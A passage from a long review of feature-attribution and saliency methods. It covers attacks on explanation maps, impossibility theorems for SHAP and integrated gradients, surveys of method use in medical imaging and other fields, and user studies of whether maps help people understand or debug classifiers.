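An explanation can also change more when a model has more inputs, because many tiny changes add up. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a model that applies a single curved function to a weighted sum of its inputs. If each input changes by ε in the worst direction, the slopes change by a proportion that grows with ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For d equal weights whose squares add up to 1, that sum is √d, which is 10 for 100 inputs and 100 for 10,000. The same change also shifts this model's output,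 but in deeper networks the direction that most affects the explanation can be at right angles to the one that most affects the prediction.

### Smoothing the explanation

If sharp edges cause the problem, rounding them off should help. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with the softplus function,

(1/β) × log(1 + e^(βx))

which has a rounded corner where the ReLU has a sharp one. A smaller β makes the corner rounder, and the bound on how far the map can change shrinks in proportion to β. They used the rounded network only to draw the map and left the original to make the predictions. Lowering β to around 1 recovered the original maps from manipulated photographs for all six methods. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, but typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, though with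 much less success.

However, the smoothed map explains a smoothed copy of the network, so it leaves out some of what the real network does. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that at low β, gradient maps start to resemble those from guided backpropagation. The resemblance may be harmless, but it is a good reason to run a randomisation test on smoothed maps before relying on them.

The alternative is to train the network so that its maps are harder to manipulate, as *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) proposes. However, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) concluded in *EvalAttAI* that robust networks in general may not be more explainable, even though their maps look more plausible. They did find one type of robust network that was consistently more explainable when they used the plain gradient.

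### Impossibility theorems for SHAP and integrated gradients

Attacks show that particular explanations can go wrong. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that SHAP and integrated gradients can give different scores to models that behave identically around an input, and the same score to models that behave in opposite ways.

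Three models with a single input x show how this happens. We want to explain each of them at x = 1, with a baseline of 0:

- A(x) = x
- B(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that
- C(x) = 11x − 5 up to x = 0.5, and x after that

All three return 1 at x = 1. At the baseline, A and B return 0 and C returns −5. Completeness requires the feature scores to add up to the difference between the two outputs, so with only one feature, its score must equal that difference. A and B both get a score of 1, although raising x slightly would increase A and decrease B. C gets a score of 6, although it is identical to A near x = 1. The gradient is 1 for A, −1 for B and 1 for C, which correctly describes how each responds to small changes in x.

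The main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviours in question inside that neighbourhood with any function made of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough.

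Suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Whatever rule the user applies to the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of reporting "falls" when the output falls, and specificity is the probability of not reporting "falls" when the output rises. Each is taken for the model on which it is lowest. A rule with a sensitivity of 80% has a specificity of at most 20%, which is no better than guessing "falls" 80% of the time without looking at the model.

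Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from medicine, in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria for a clinical trial had no effect on the survival results. The values don't justify that conclusion, because a feature can score zero when the model returns the same output at the input and at the baseline, even if the output changes steeply around the input.

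The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee for all models in the class, but does not show that networks trained on real data resemble the counterexamples. It does not apply to linear models, because the methods explain them correctly.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight data sets, five with tables and three with images. They tested whether five explanation methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. To find the correct answers, they changed the feature by up to 10% of its range and ran the model. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tables, but all five methods were close to guessing on images. The image experiments are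 weaker evidence about how saliency maps are used in practice, because they tested single pixels and people usually look at whole regions.

SHAP and integrated gradients can still divide the difference between an output and a baseline among the features, as they are defined to do. To find out what would happen if a feature changed, it is safer to change the feature and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to ten pixels that might contain a watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

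Another solution is to use simpler models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs. They studied tabular data and proved that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative if slopes and curvature are low. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), however, proves that standard attributions can fail even on very simple functions when features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

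### Is the explanation bad, or is the model fragile?

Ghorbani and colleagues do not think their results show that the methods are broken. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one exact image, both before and after the change, and the maps differ because that sensitivity differs between the two images. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, also reports that recent research attributes such differences to the networks' jagged decision boundaries. Günther and colleagues attribute the negative findings in general to the complexity of the models, which they think local explanations are too limited to analyse reliably.

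Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, provide some direct evidence that a model can change its reasoning without changing its answer. They built a film review classifier in two parts. One part selected about 20% of the words, and the other made the prediction from those words alone. They then searched for rewordings that kept the meaning and the predicted label but changed the selection, so that a faithful explanation would also have to change. When they could replace 10% of the words, they found a version with no overlap in the selected words for 31.8% of the reviews. When they could replace 20%, they found one for 50.5%.

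These percentages come from a search for the worst case, so ordinary rewording would presumably have less effect. The argument is also weaker against Dombrowski and colleagues, who kept all the network's outputs nearly constant, not just the label, although even identical outputs can come from different computations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) interprets the manipulated maps differently, as two explanations that fit the model's behaviour equally well but have very different content. On this view, the behaviour does not determine the map that is supposed to explain it. One objection is that the maps belong to two slightly different images, each with a definite gradient. The paper's argument is more convincing if the user wants to know which parts of the photograph matter, since the photograph has not visibly changed.

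A similar problem arises when a model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that in 68% of 77 public data sets, the ranking of features by importance was unstable when only the random training seed changed. In a credit model, for example, income and debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so either may rank first. They proved that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay stable under retraining and order all the features. They do not blame SHAP, because it calculates the correct Shapley values for each model. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties.

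*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robustness should help researchers find faithful explanations. Robustness is not sufficient, however, because a procedure that ignores the model can produce perfectly stable explanations. Robustness can even be harmful. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved that for some models, no attribution method can produce explanations that both vary smoothly with the input and always point people towards a change that would get them a better decision.

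We can see why from a model that accepts anyone with x² ≥ 1, where people can change x by at most 1. Someone at x = −0.1 must lower x to be accepted, because raising it reaches only 0.9. Someone at x = 0.1 must raise it. A useful explanation therefore has to switch from negative to positive near x = 0. The explanation itself can't be zero at any point, because someone at x = 0 also needs a direction. It therefore has to jump, which means two almost identical people must get opposite advice.

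The evidence that the models are fragile is strong, at least for gradients, but it does not make the maps safe to use. A map that is correct only for one exact set of pixel values gives a doctor little reason to examine the region it highlights. Knowing that the method calculated its scores correctly does not help an auditor either, because a developer can build a model that misleads an audit based on explanations.

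## Did use of the criticised methods fall?

Nobody appears to have measured how use of each attribution method changed after the critiques. Reviews of particular research fields give some counts, but almost none can be compared with a count from before 2018. The reviews show that Grad-CAM and SHAP are popular and that some researchers still use guided backpropagation, but not whether its use has fallen.

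Continued use is more worrying for some methods than for others. Guided backpropagation failed the 2018 randomisation tests on ordinary image classifiers, so people who still use it to explain such a classifier have probably missed the criticism or disagree with it. Grad-CAM passed, so its popularity does not mean that people ignored the tests. The tests did not cover LIME or SHAP. The impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients dates from 2022, so it could not have reduced their use before then.

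### Guided backpropagation

Some machine learning researchers accepted the criticism quickly. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020), which proposes a new method, describes the methods that failed the tests as inadequate in many domains. It also cites Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation roughly reconstructs the input image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says guided backpropagation once looked ground-breaking, but people have since realised it does not work.

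Researchers in other fields still use guided backpropagation. Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals*, trained networks to locate an abnormal electrical pathway in the heart. Their data were 8,842 simulated electrocardiograms from a computer model of one person's heart. They explained the results with guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM, and proposed an index that summarises the explanations to show which of the twelve electrocardiogram leads matter most. They compared the explanations with known patterns of electrical activity in the heart, which tests whether the explanations are plausible but not whether they are faithful to how the networks work.

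Two brain imaging papers from 2026 also use guided backpropagation. *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies* applies it to scans of people with Parkinson's disease. *Deep Learning for Classifying and Cognitive Profiling of Subcortical Vascular Cognitive Impairment* applies it to patients whose cognitive problems come from diseased blood vessels in the brain. It also runs a statistical test across the patients' maps to find regions that stand out consistently. The test reduces the noise in individual maps, but if the maps partly reproduce the scans, structures that all brains share will also stand out consistently, whether or not the network relied on them.

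Another 2026 paper, *Explainable AI-driven diagnosis model for early glaucoma detection*, uses guided backpropagation as one of its explanation methods. *Explainable Machine Learning for Tower-Radar Monitoring of Wind Turbine Blades* warns that guided backpropagation is not a true attribution method under the axiomatic theory, but recommends guided Grad-CAM, which depends on it and also failed the 2018 tests.

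These papers prove that use continues, but they cannot show how common it is. A review by Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, suggests that it is rare in at least one field. They list the methods in 61 studies published from 2022 to 2026, and guided backpropagation is not among them, although four entries mention only unspecified "saliency maps", alone or with other methods. Even a true count of zero would leave some uncertainty. If 5% of all such studies used the method, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 61 would be

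0.95⁶¹ ≈ 0.04

so a share of a few per cent is quite possible. Without a similar count from before 2018, we cannot tell whether the share fell.

### Grad-CAM and integrated gradients

Grad-CAM dominates medical imaging. The table below compares the dental review with *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, which covers photographs of the mouth, and *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, where few of the explanations concern images. The totals include only studies that explained a model, and some studies used several methods.

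| Review | Studies with an explanation | Grad-CAM | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Hammad and colleagues | 61 | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* | 47 | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* | 61 | not listed | 9 | 1 |

Other imaging reviews had similar findings. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026) found in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* that Grad-CAM and its variants were the most common family of methods in 32 studies of three-dimensional scans. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* covered 305 studies that explained a model after training. Of these, 163 used visual methods such as Grad-CAM, other saliency maps and attention maps, while 111 used methods such as SHAP and LIME.

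*Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* comes closest to showing a trend over time, with counts of explanation methods for each year from 2017 to 2026. Grad-CAM became the standard choice and appeared in 9 of the 19 studies from 2026. Use of LIME and SHAP grew more slowly, and researchers now often combine them with Grad-CAM.

Shares like these depend heavily on which studies a reviewer includes. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 40 of 213 studies used any explanation method. Even the most popular explanation method in that field could therefore appear in only a small fraction of papers.

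Grad-CAM's popularity is consistent with the 2018 results, but that doesn't show that researchers chose the method because of them. Al-Hammad and colleagues found that 56 of the 61 studies checked in some way, usually by eye, whether the explanations pointed to anatomically sensible places. None tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

Integrated gradients, which gave mixed results in 2018, seem much less common in these fields. Only two of the 61 dental studies used them. Again, there is no earlier count to compare this with, and the method may never have been popular in dentistry.

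### SHAP and LIME

Use of SHAP was growing in remote sensing, the analysis of data from satellites and aircraft. In *Opening the Black-Box*, Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024) searched three databases for papers that explained machine learning models in this field. They found more than 94 papers that used methods that fit a simple model around one prediction, among which they count SHAP and LIME. Most of these papers used SHAP. Another 72 papers used methods that pass a signal back through the network, mainly Grad-CAM and its relatives. Use of the first group of methods was growing, while use of the second had stagnated.

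This may have happened because researchers changed their models and then picked explanation methods to suit them, rather than because they were responding late to the critiques of gradient methods. Most of the papers in the first group explained models built from decision trees, which have no gradients. Papers on transformers, a newer type of neural network, mostly interpreted the network's attention weights instead.

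SHAP is not used everywhere outside imaging. In the palliative care review, nine of the 61 studies with explanations used SHAP, and 45 ranked features by importance in some other way.

None of these reviews shows whether the 2022 theorem reduced the use of SHAP. Finding out would require comparable samples from before and after the theorem, and the remote sensing search ended in 2023, too early for much of an effect to appear.

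### How many papers evaluate their explanations?

*What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) reviewed 187 papers that applied a model to a practical problem and called it explainable, and found that 152 of them (81%) did not evaluate the explanation method. If the critiques had changed practice, researchers who kept using the methods might at least have begun to check them. The papers came from a Scopus search for English-language application papers from 2016 to 2022 that mentioned SHAP or LIME. The search returned 487 papers, and Mainali and Weber removed those without open access and those that did not fit.

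The standard was lenient, since a case study could count as an evaluation. Papers that used existing tools did worst. Of the 138 that relied on SHAP, LIME or a combination of methods, 119 (86%) had no evaluation, compared with 33 of the 49 (67%) that proposed a new explanation method. Mainali and Weber selected papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME, so their results describe how people use these two methods but not how common the two are among all explanation methods.

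Specialists who invent methods evaluate them more often. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched paper titles from twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpret". They found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. A third supported their method only with examples that looked convincing, 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% ran a study with people. Fewer than a quarter of those studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

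Practice was improving during those years. The share of papers that offered only examples fell and the share with quantitative evaluations rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. But the improvement began before the 2018 critique, and Nauta and colleagues did not try to separate the critique's influence from the general growth of the field.

A much lower figure for tests with people has attracted attention since. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, including preprints. They then searched titles and abstracts for phrases about testing with people, which left 253 papers, and read those. They found that 128 had tested explanations with people:

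128 / 18,254 = 0.7%

This is a lower limit, because Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers. Their search required a word such as "user" or "human" followed closely by one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". The second group of words did not include "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". The total also includes work that may not need a user study, such as research that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten tests, the share would still be only 7%.

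The 22% and the 0.7% are therefore compatible. Nauta and colleagues read every paper in a selective sample of new methods, whereas Suh and colleagues filtered a very large and varied literature by title and abstract. Some of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were weak, because they involved only two or three experts or because the paper did not report the number of participants.

### Uptake of the randomisation test

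The randomisation test is cheap and needs no participants, so it could have spread quickly. By 2020 it had not. Nauta and colleagues list which papers used each quantitative test, drawing on the 312 papers with new methods and 49 others that applied or evaluated existing ones. In these 361 papers:

- 5 randomised the model's weights
- 3 randomised the training labels
- 31 removed or added features in order of importance and measured the effect on the output
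- 62 compared explanations with what domain knowledge would lead people to expect

The last kind of comparison, by far the most common of the four, mainly measures plausibility.

The count of five probably understates early uptake. Many papers in the sample came out before the test existed, and Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices, where researchers often report extra checks. Their title search would also have missed papers with "saliency" in the title but no word such as "explain", including "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" itself.

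Some developers of new methods adopted the randomisation test, including Gupta and Arora in 2019, but it is unclear how many have done so since 2020. Tests that remove or add parts of the input remain an accepted way to evaluate a new method. For example, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, start with a blank or blurred image and restore its regions in the order of importance given by a saliency map. The class probability should rise steeply if the map has identified the regions that most affect the model's prediction. They also run the process in reverse. Unlike the randomisation test, these tests require no change to the model.

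Knowledge of the test has spread further than its use. Al-Hammad and colleagues cite it and recommend checking whether saliency maps respond to changes in a model's weights. Höhl and colleagues describe it to remote sensing researchers, but write that most of the backpropagation methods failed, although the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. A reader who relied on this summary might reject methods that passed, or conclude that it makes no difference which backpropagation method they use.

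### Why citations cannot show belief

Citation counts are a poor measure of use. Mainali and Weber report that in spring 2023 Google Scholar listed 12,740 citations for the paper that introduced SHAP and 12,504 for the one that introduced LIME, yet in their sample 102 papers relied on SHAP and only 17 on LIME. The sample is small and ends in 2022, but a sixfold difference is probably not due to chance. Many papers presumably cite LIME as background without running it.

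Papers also cite a method to criticise it. Critics of guided backpropagation have reason to cite the paper that introduced it, so a successful refutation can raise that paper's citation count.

Growth in the field can also hide a fall in a method's share of papers. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 papers used a method in one year and 600 of 6,000 used it five years later. Citations would probably rise because three times as many papers used the method, even though its share had fallen from 20% to 10%.

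Software download counts have similar weaknesses. Automated systems can download the same package again each time they rebuild a program, and a user may run only one of a dozen methods in a package. Even a reliable count of use would not measure trust in a method, because someone can add a heat map to a paper without trusting it.

Counting papers that mention a method by name can also be inaccurate. *Generative Data Augmentation for ArUco-Free RGB-Based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation* (2026) says it uses "Guided Backpropagation", but the procedure it describes is the plain gradient. A search for the name would count this paper under the wrong method.

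### The study that would settle the matter

A convincing study would take random samples of papers from each year since about 2015, in several fields, and keep those that explain a model. At least two people would read each paper and record which method the researchers ran, judging by the equations and code where possible. They would also record whether the paper cites a critique, whether it accepts or disputes that critique, and whether it tests the explanations.

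The study would also need a comparison group, because a method can lose users for reasons that have nothing to do with criticism. The plain gradient is a natural comparison for guided backpropagation: it costs about the same, works on the same networks and passed the 2018 tests. If G is the share of papers that use guided backpropagation and C is the share that use the plain gradient, a first estimate of the effect of the critique is

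(G after − G before) − (C after − C before)

For example, if guided backpropagation fell from 12% to 5% and the plain gradient fell from 10% to 8%, the estimate would be −7 − (−2) = −5 percentage points. The other two points of guided backpropagation's fall would reflect a general move away from gradient maps.

This estimate would be too large if people who gave up guided backpropagation switched to the plain gradient, because the switch would have raised C. Researchers could check for this by comparing fields where papers often cite the critiques with fields where they rarely do. If the critiques caused the decline, it should be earlier or steeper where people had read them.

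To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 1,100 papers from before the critique and as many from after it. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* counts methods by year, but its 19 studies from 2026 are far too few to detect a change of that size.

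## For which tasks do attribution methods still help?

Some people who still use a criticised method may have good reasons. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues judged the methods that failed their tests inadequate only for tasks that depend on the model or its training data, such as debugging and finding outliers. Defenders can reply that many users have more modest goals.

### The case for continued use

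One argument is that saliency maps are for exploration. If a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, a developer can edit the photograph to check whether the model relies on the snow, so a misleading map wastes some time but does little other harm.

Maps may also be good enough for rough localisation. A hospital might have thousands of X-rays labelled "pneumonia" but none on which a radiologist has outlined the affected area. According to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, an overview of the field, researchers widely use Grad-CAM to find lesions in such cases because it works with a classifier trained with only these labels. Grad-CAM and its predecessor are popular because they are simple and practical, according to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*.

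A more theoretical argument is that an attribution describes a function and need not recover the mechanism inside it. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics such as the mean, which reduce a complicated object to a few numbers. The mean does this for a data set, and an attribution method does it for a model:

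F(f, D, x) = a list of k numbers

where f is the model, D is the distribution of the data and x is the input to explain. The gradient, SHAP and Grad-CAM all fit this definition, and so do a model's error rate and measures of its fairness. Nobody rejects the median income because it does not reveal what each household earns. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to reject the gradient just because it leaves out most of what a network does.

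But the comparison also requires people to know what question a statistic answers. Counterfactual explanations meet this requirement because they show what would have to change for the model to give a different prediction. Bordt and colleagues think attribution methods generally do not. These methods are all supposed to show which features are important, but they often give very different answers for the same prediction, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. If a direct measure of some property exists, as it does for fairness, Bordt and colleagues recommend using it instead of inferring the property from an explanation.

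This criticism is a little too harsh on the plain gradient, which does measure how very small changes to the input affect the model's output. But few users want to know that, and experiments are needed to find out whether attribution maps help with the questions they do ask.

### Predicting a model's behaviour

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output on new inputs. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested how well people can do this with a model that answers questions about photographs, such as what colour an umbrella is. Each of 280 online workers saw 100 photographs with the same question, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its answer.

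Workers' test accuracy rose from about 63% to 76% on the first task and from 21% to 51% on the second when they learned after each practice photograph how the model had done. Grad-CAM maps, attention maps and the model's confidence scores made no statistically significant difference, with or without this feedback.

The maps may have contained information that people could not extract. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and general image features. People may also see patterns that are not there. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

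Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that saliency maps slightly improved people's predictions of a classifier's output. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether an image classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar examples along with the classifier's results. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). When the classifier was wrong, even participants with maps predicted its output correctly less than half of the time.

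The maps also changed what people noticed. Among participants with maps, 84% of the features they mentioned were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% among those without maps. The rest were mostly general properties such as lighting and contrast, which can affect a classifier's output but have no particular location for a map to highlight.

A much larger experiment gives some idea of when maps help. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested six attribution methods on three tasks with 1,150 online participants. One comparison group saw no explanations, and a control group saw heat maps made from the image alone, without the model. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. They did this three times.

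In one task, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by their backgrounds, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the classifier's outputs correctly, while people who had seen no explanations predicted 63% correctly. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. The control maps did not help, so the improvement did not come only from people paying more attention to images with heat maps.

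The benefit was smaller when the model classified leaves from two plant families that non-experts cannot tell apart by shape. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients raised accuracy in the last round from 79% to 82–86%. For photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused, no method helped.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights the ear, the user still doesn't know whether the ear's shape, size or colour mattered. In their data, methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This explanation is plausible, but there were only three tasks, and other differences between the tasks could have produced the same pattern.

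They also found that a common test of faithfulness, which removes the highest-scoring pixels, did not predict which methods would help people. Some of the methods that did best on this test were among the least useful to participants. A map with a poor faithfulness score can therefore still be helpful, which supports the defence, but developers cannot rely on this score to choose a helpful method.

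Most participants in these experiments were not experts in machine learning. Experts might benefit more, and Bordt and colleagues expect explanations to help mainly experts, but the participants in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study had technical backgrounds that did not seem to help them much.

### Finding bugs and misleading cues

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers. In one experiment, every bird in the training photographs appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then sorted photographs of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

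The maps did highlight the backgrounds. For all 15 methods, the maps' structural similarity (SSIM) to the expected map was between 0.78 and 0.98. This standard was lenient because each method's expected map was partly based on its own scores for the background alone. When the maps were compared with a plain mask of the background instead, SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods and below 0.1 for the other two.

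Maps were less useful for finding mislabelled training images. The researchers mislabelled 10% of the images, then compared the maps for these images with maps from a network that had learned the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer would have had little chance of using the maps to find the mislabelled images.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw predictions with maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 2 for a model that relied on backgrounds and 4 for a sound model. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Testers rejected the other faulty models more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were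 wrong.

The sky and the bamboo were easy to see. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the developer does not know what to look for. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. To check this reliance, they added the cue to images that lacked it and measured how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the cue. They classed a network as reliant if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

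When hand X-rays contained the tag, maps from the network that relied on the tag highlighted it, and scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to the ideal map. But maps from the normal network also highlighted the tag, and scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though that network did not use it. Guided backpropagation scored highest for both networks, as expected of a method that largely redraws the image. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. A map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the X-ray, so a developer who checks only X-rays without the tag will probably miss the problem.

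In an accompanying study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated models for deployment. Participants who did not know about the cues gave the model that relied on them a median rating of 4 out of 5 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The median with SmoothGrad was also 3 among people who had been warned about possible cues. The median fell to 2 only when people knew about the cues and used TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user defines in advance.

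*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect unknown cues, and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective. This does not contradict the results with people, because an explanation can contain traces of a cue that a user doesn't notice.

These findings weaken the argument from exploration. Maps are most dependable when a developer already suspects a visible cue, chooses images that contain it and explains the class associated with it. But that developer can usually test the suspicion more directly by adding the cue to other images and counting how often the prediction changes, as the researchers did to find out which networks relied on it. This test does not depend on anyone's reading of a map. Maps are therefore mainly useful as a quick first look, before the developer knows what to edit.

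Models can also combine several cues. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) trained networks on images with up to three white objects (a letter, a large box and a small box) on a black background. They controlled how the objects related to the labels, so they knew which objects each network relied on.

When a network relied on one object, most methods gave that object more than half of the total score on average, although the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. All the methods did worse when a network relied on a combination of objects, for example if it returned 1 only when both boxes were present. Even the better ones, such as integrated gradients, barely reached half on average. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not have worked out the rule from the maps.

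The black background probably made gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline look better than they are, because both score black pixels as zero and so can highlight only the white objects. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method's worst-case results were far below half, even for networks that relied on a single object.

### Locating disease

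Medical researchers often check whether a saliency map overlaps with the diseased area. This is a poor test of faithfulness, since the classifier may rely on something else, but it is the right test for someone using the map to find the disease.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one showing pneumothorax (air around a lung) and the other pneumonia. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are inside the diseased area, and recall is the share of the diseased area that the map highlights.

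| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Same average mask for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average mask combines the marked areas from other patients' X-rays, so it uses neither the classifier nor the X-ray in question. Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, beat it on either data set. But XRAI's maps changed too little when Arun and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, so its success at locating disease is not good evidence that it explains the classifier. Grad-CAM did no better than the average mask on pneumothorax and did worse on pneumonia.

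The networks that located disease best had an advantage, because they learned from X-rays on which people had marked the affected areas, while the classifiers had only a label for each image. The comparison therefore shows that a trained detector is better where such markings exist, and they are becoming more common. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a data set of 18,000 chest X-rays with boxes around 22 kinds of abnormality.

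Saporta, Gui and colleagues, in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions, using a benchmark called CheXlocalize. The radiologists located the abnormalities better than every method. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. Grad-CAM's maps were more accurate when the classifier was more confident.

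The heat maps' low resolution may be part of the reason. According to The Decoder's *Clinical AI*, a news report on the study, the X-rays are typically 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each cell of a 14 by 14 map covers a square about 143 pixels wide. That is too coarse to trace a small abnormality. Pranav Rajpurkar, who helped lead the study, concluded that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual clinical decisions.

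There is less evidence about whether maps improve doctors' decisions. Arun and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians did no better with a map and a prediction than with the prediction alone. They cite another in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, which suggests that specialists' approval is a poor guide to whether a method is reliable.

Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) combined two networks to improve both the diagnosis of a muscle disease and the resulting saliency maps. The model classified about 95% of MRI images correctly, but the maps still fell short in anatomical precision and clinical usefulness when compared with reference outlines and evaluated by seven radiologists. The evidence is limited because only five of the muscle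 images had reference outlines, and the study asked radiologists about their satisfaction and trust instead of testing their diagnoses.

### Verdicts by task

In the table, a use counts as justified if people did better with maps than without them, or if the map is only a first step before a more direct test.

| Task | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a classifier relies on the background | Colin and colleagues: people predicted 84% of outputs with Grad-CAM and 63% without | Justified, if the developer then edits the background to check |
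| Learning which parts of an unfamiliar object matter | Colin and colleagues: small gains on leaves | Justified as a source of hypotheses |
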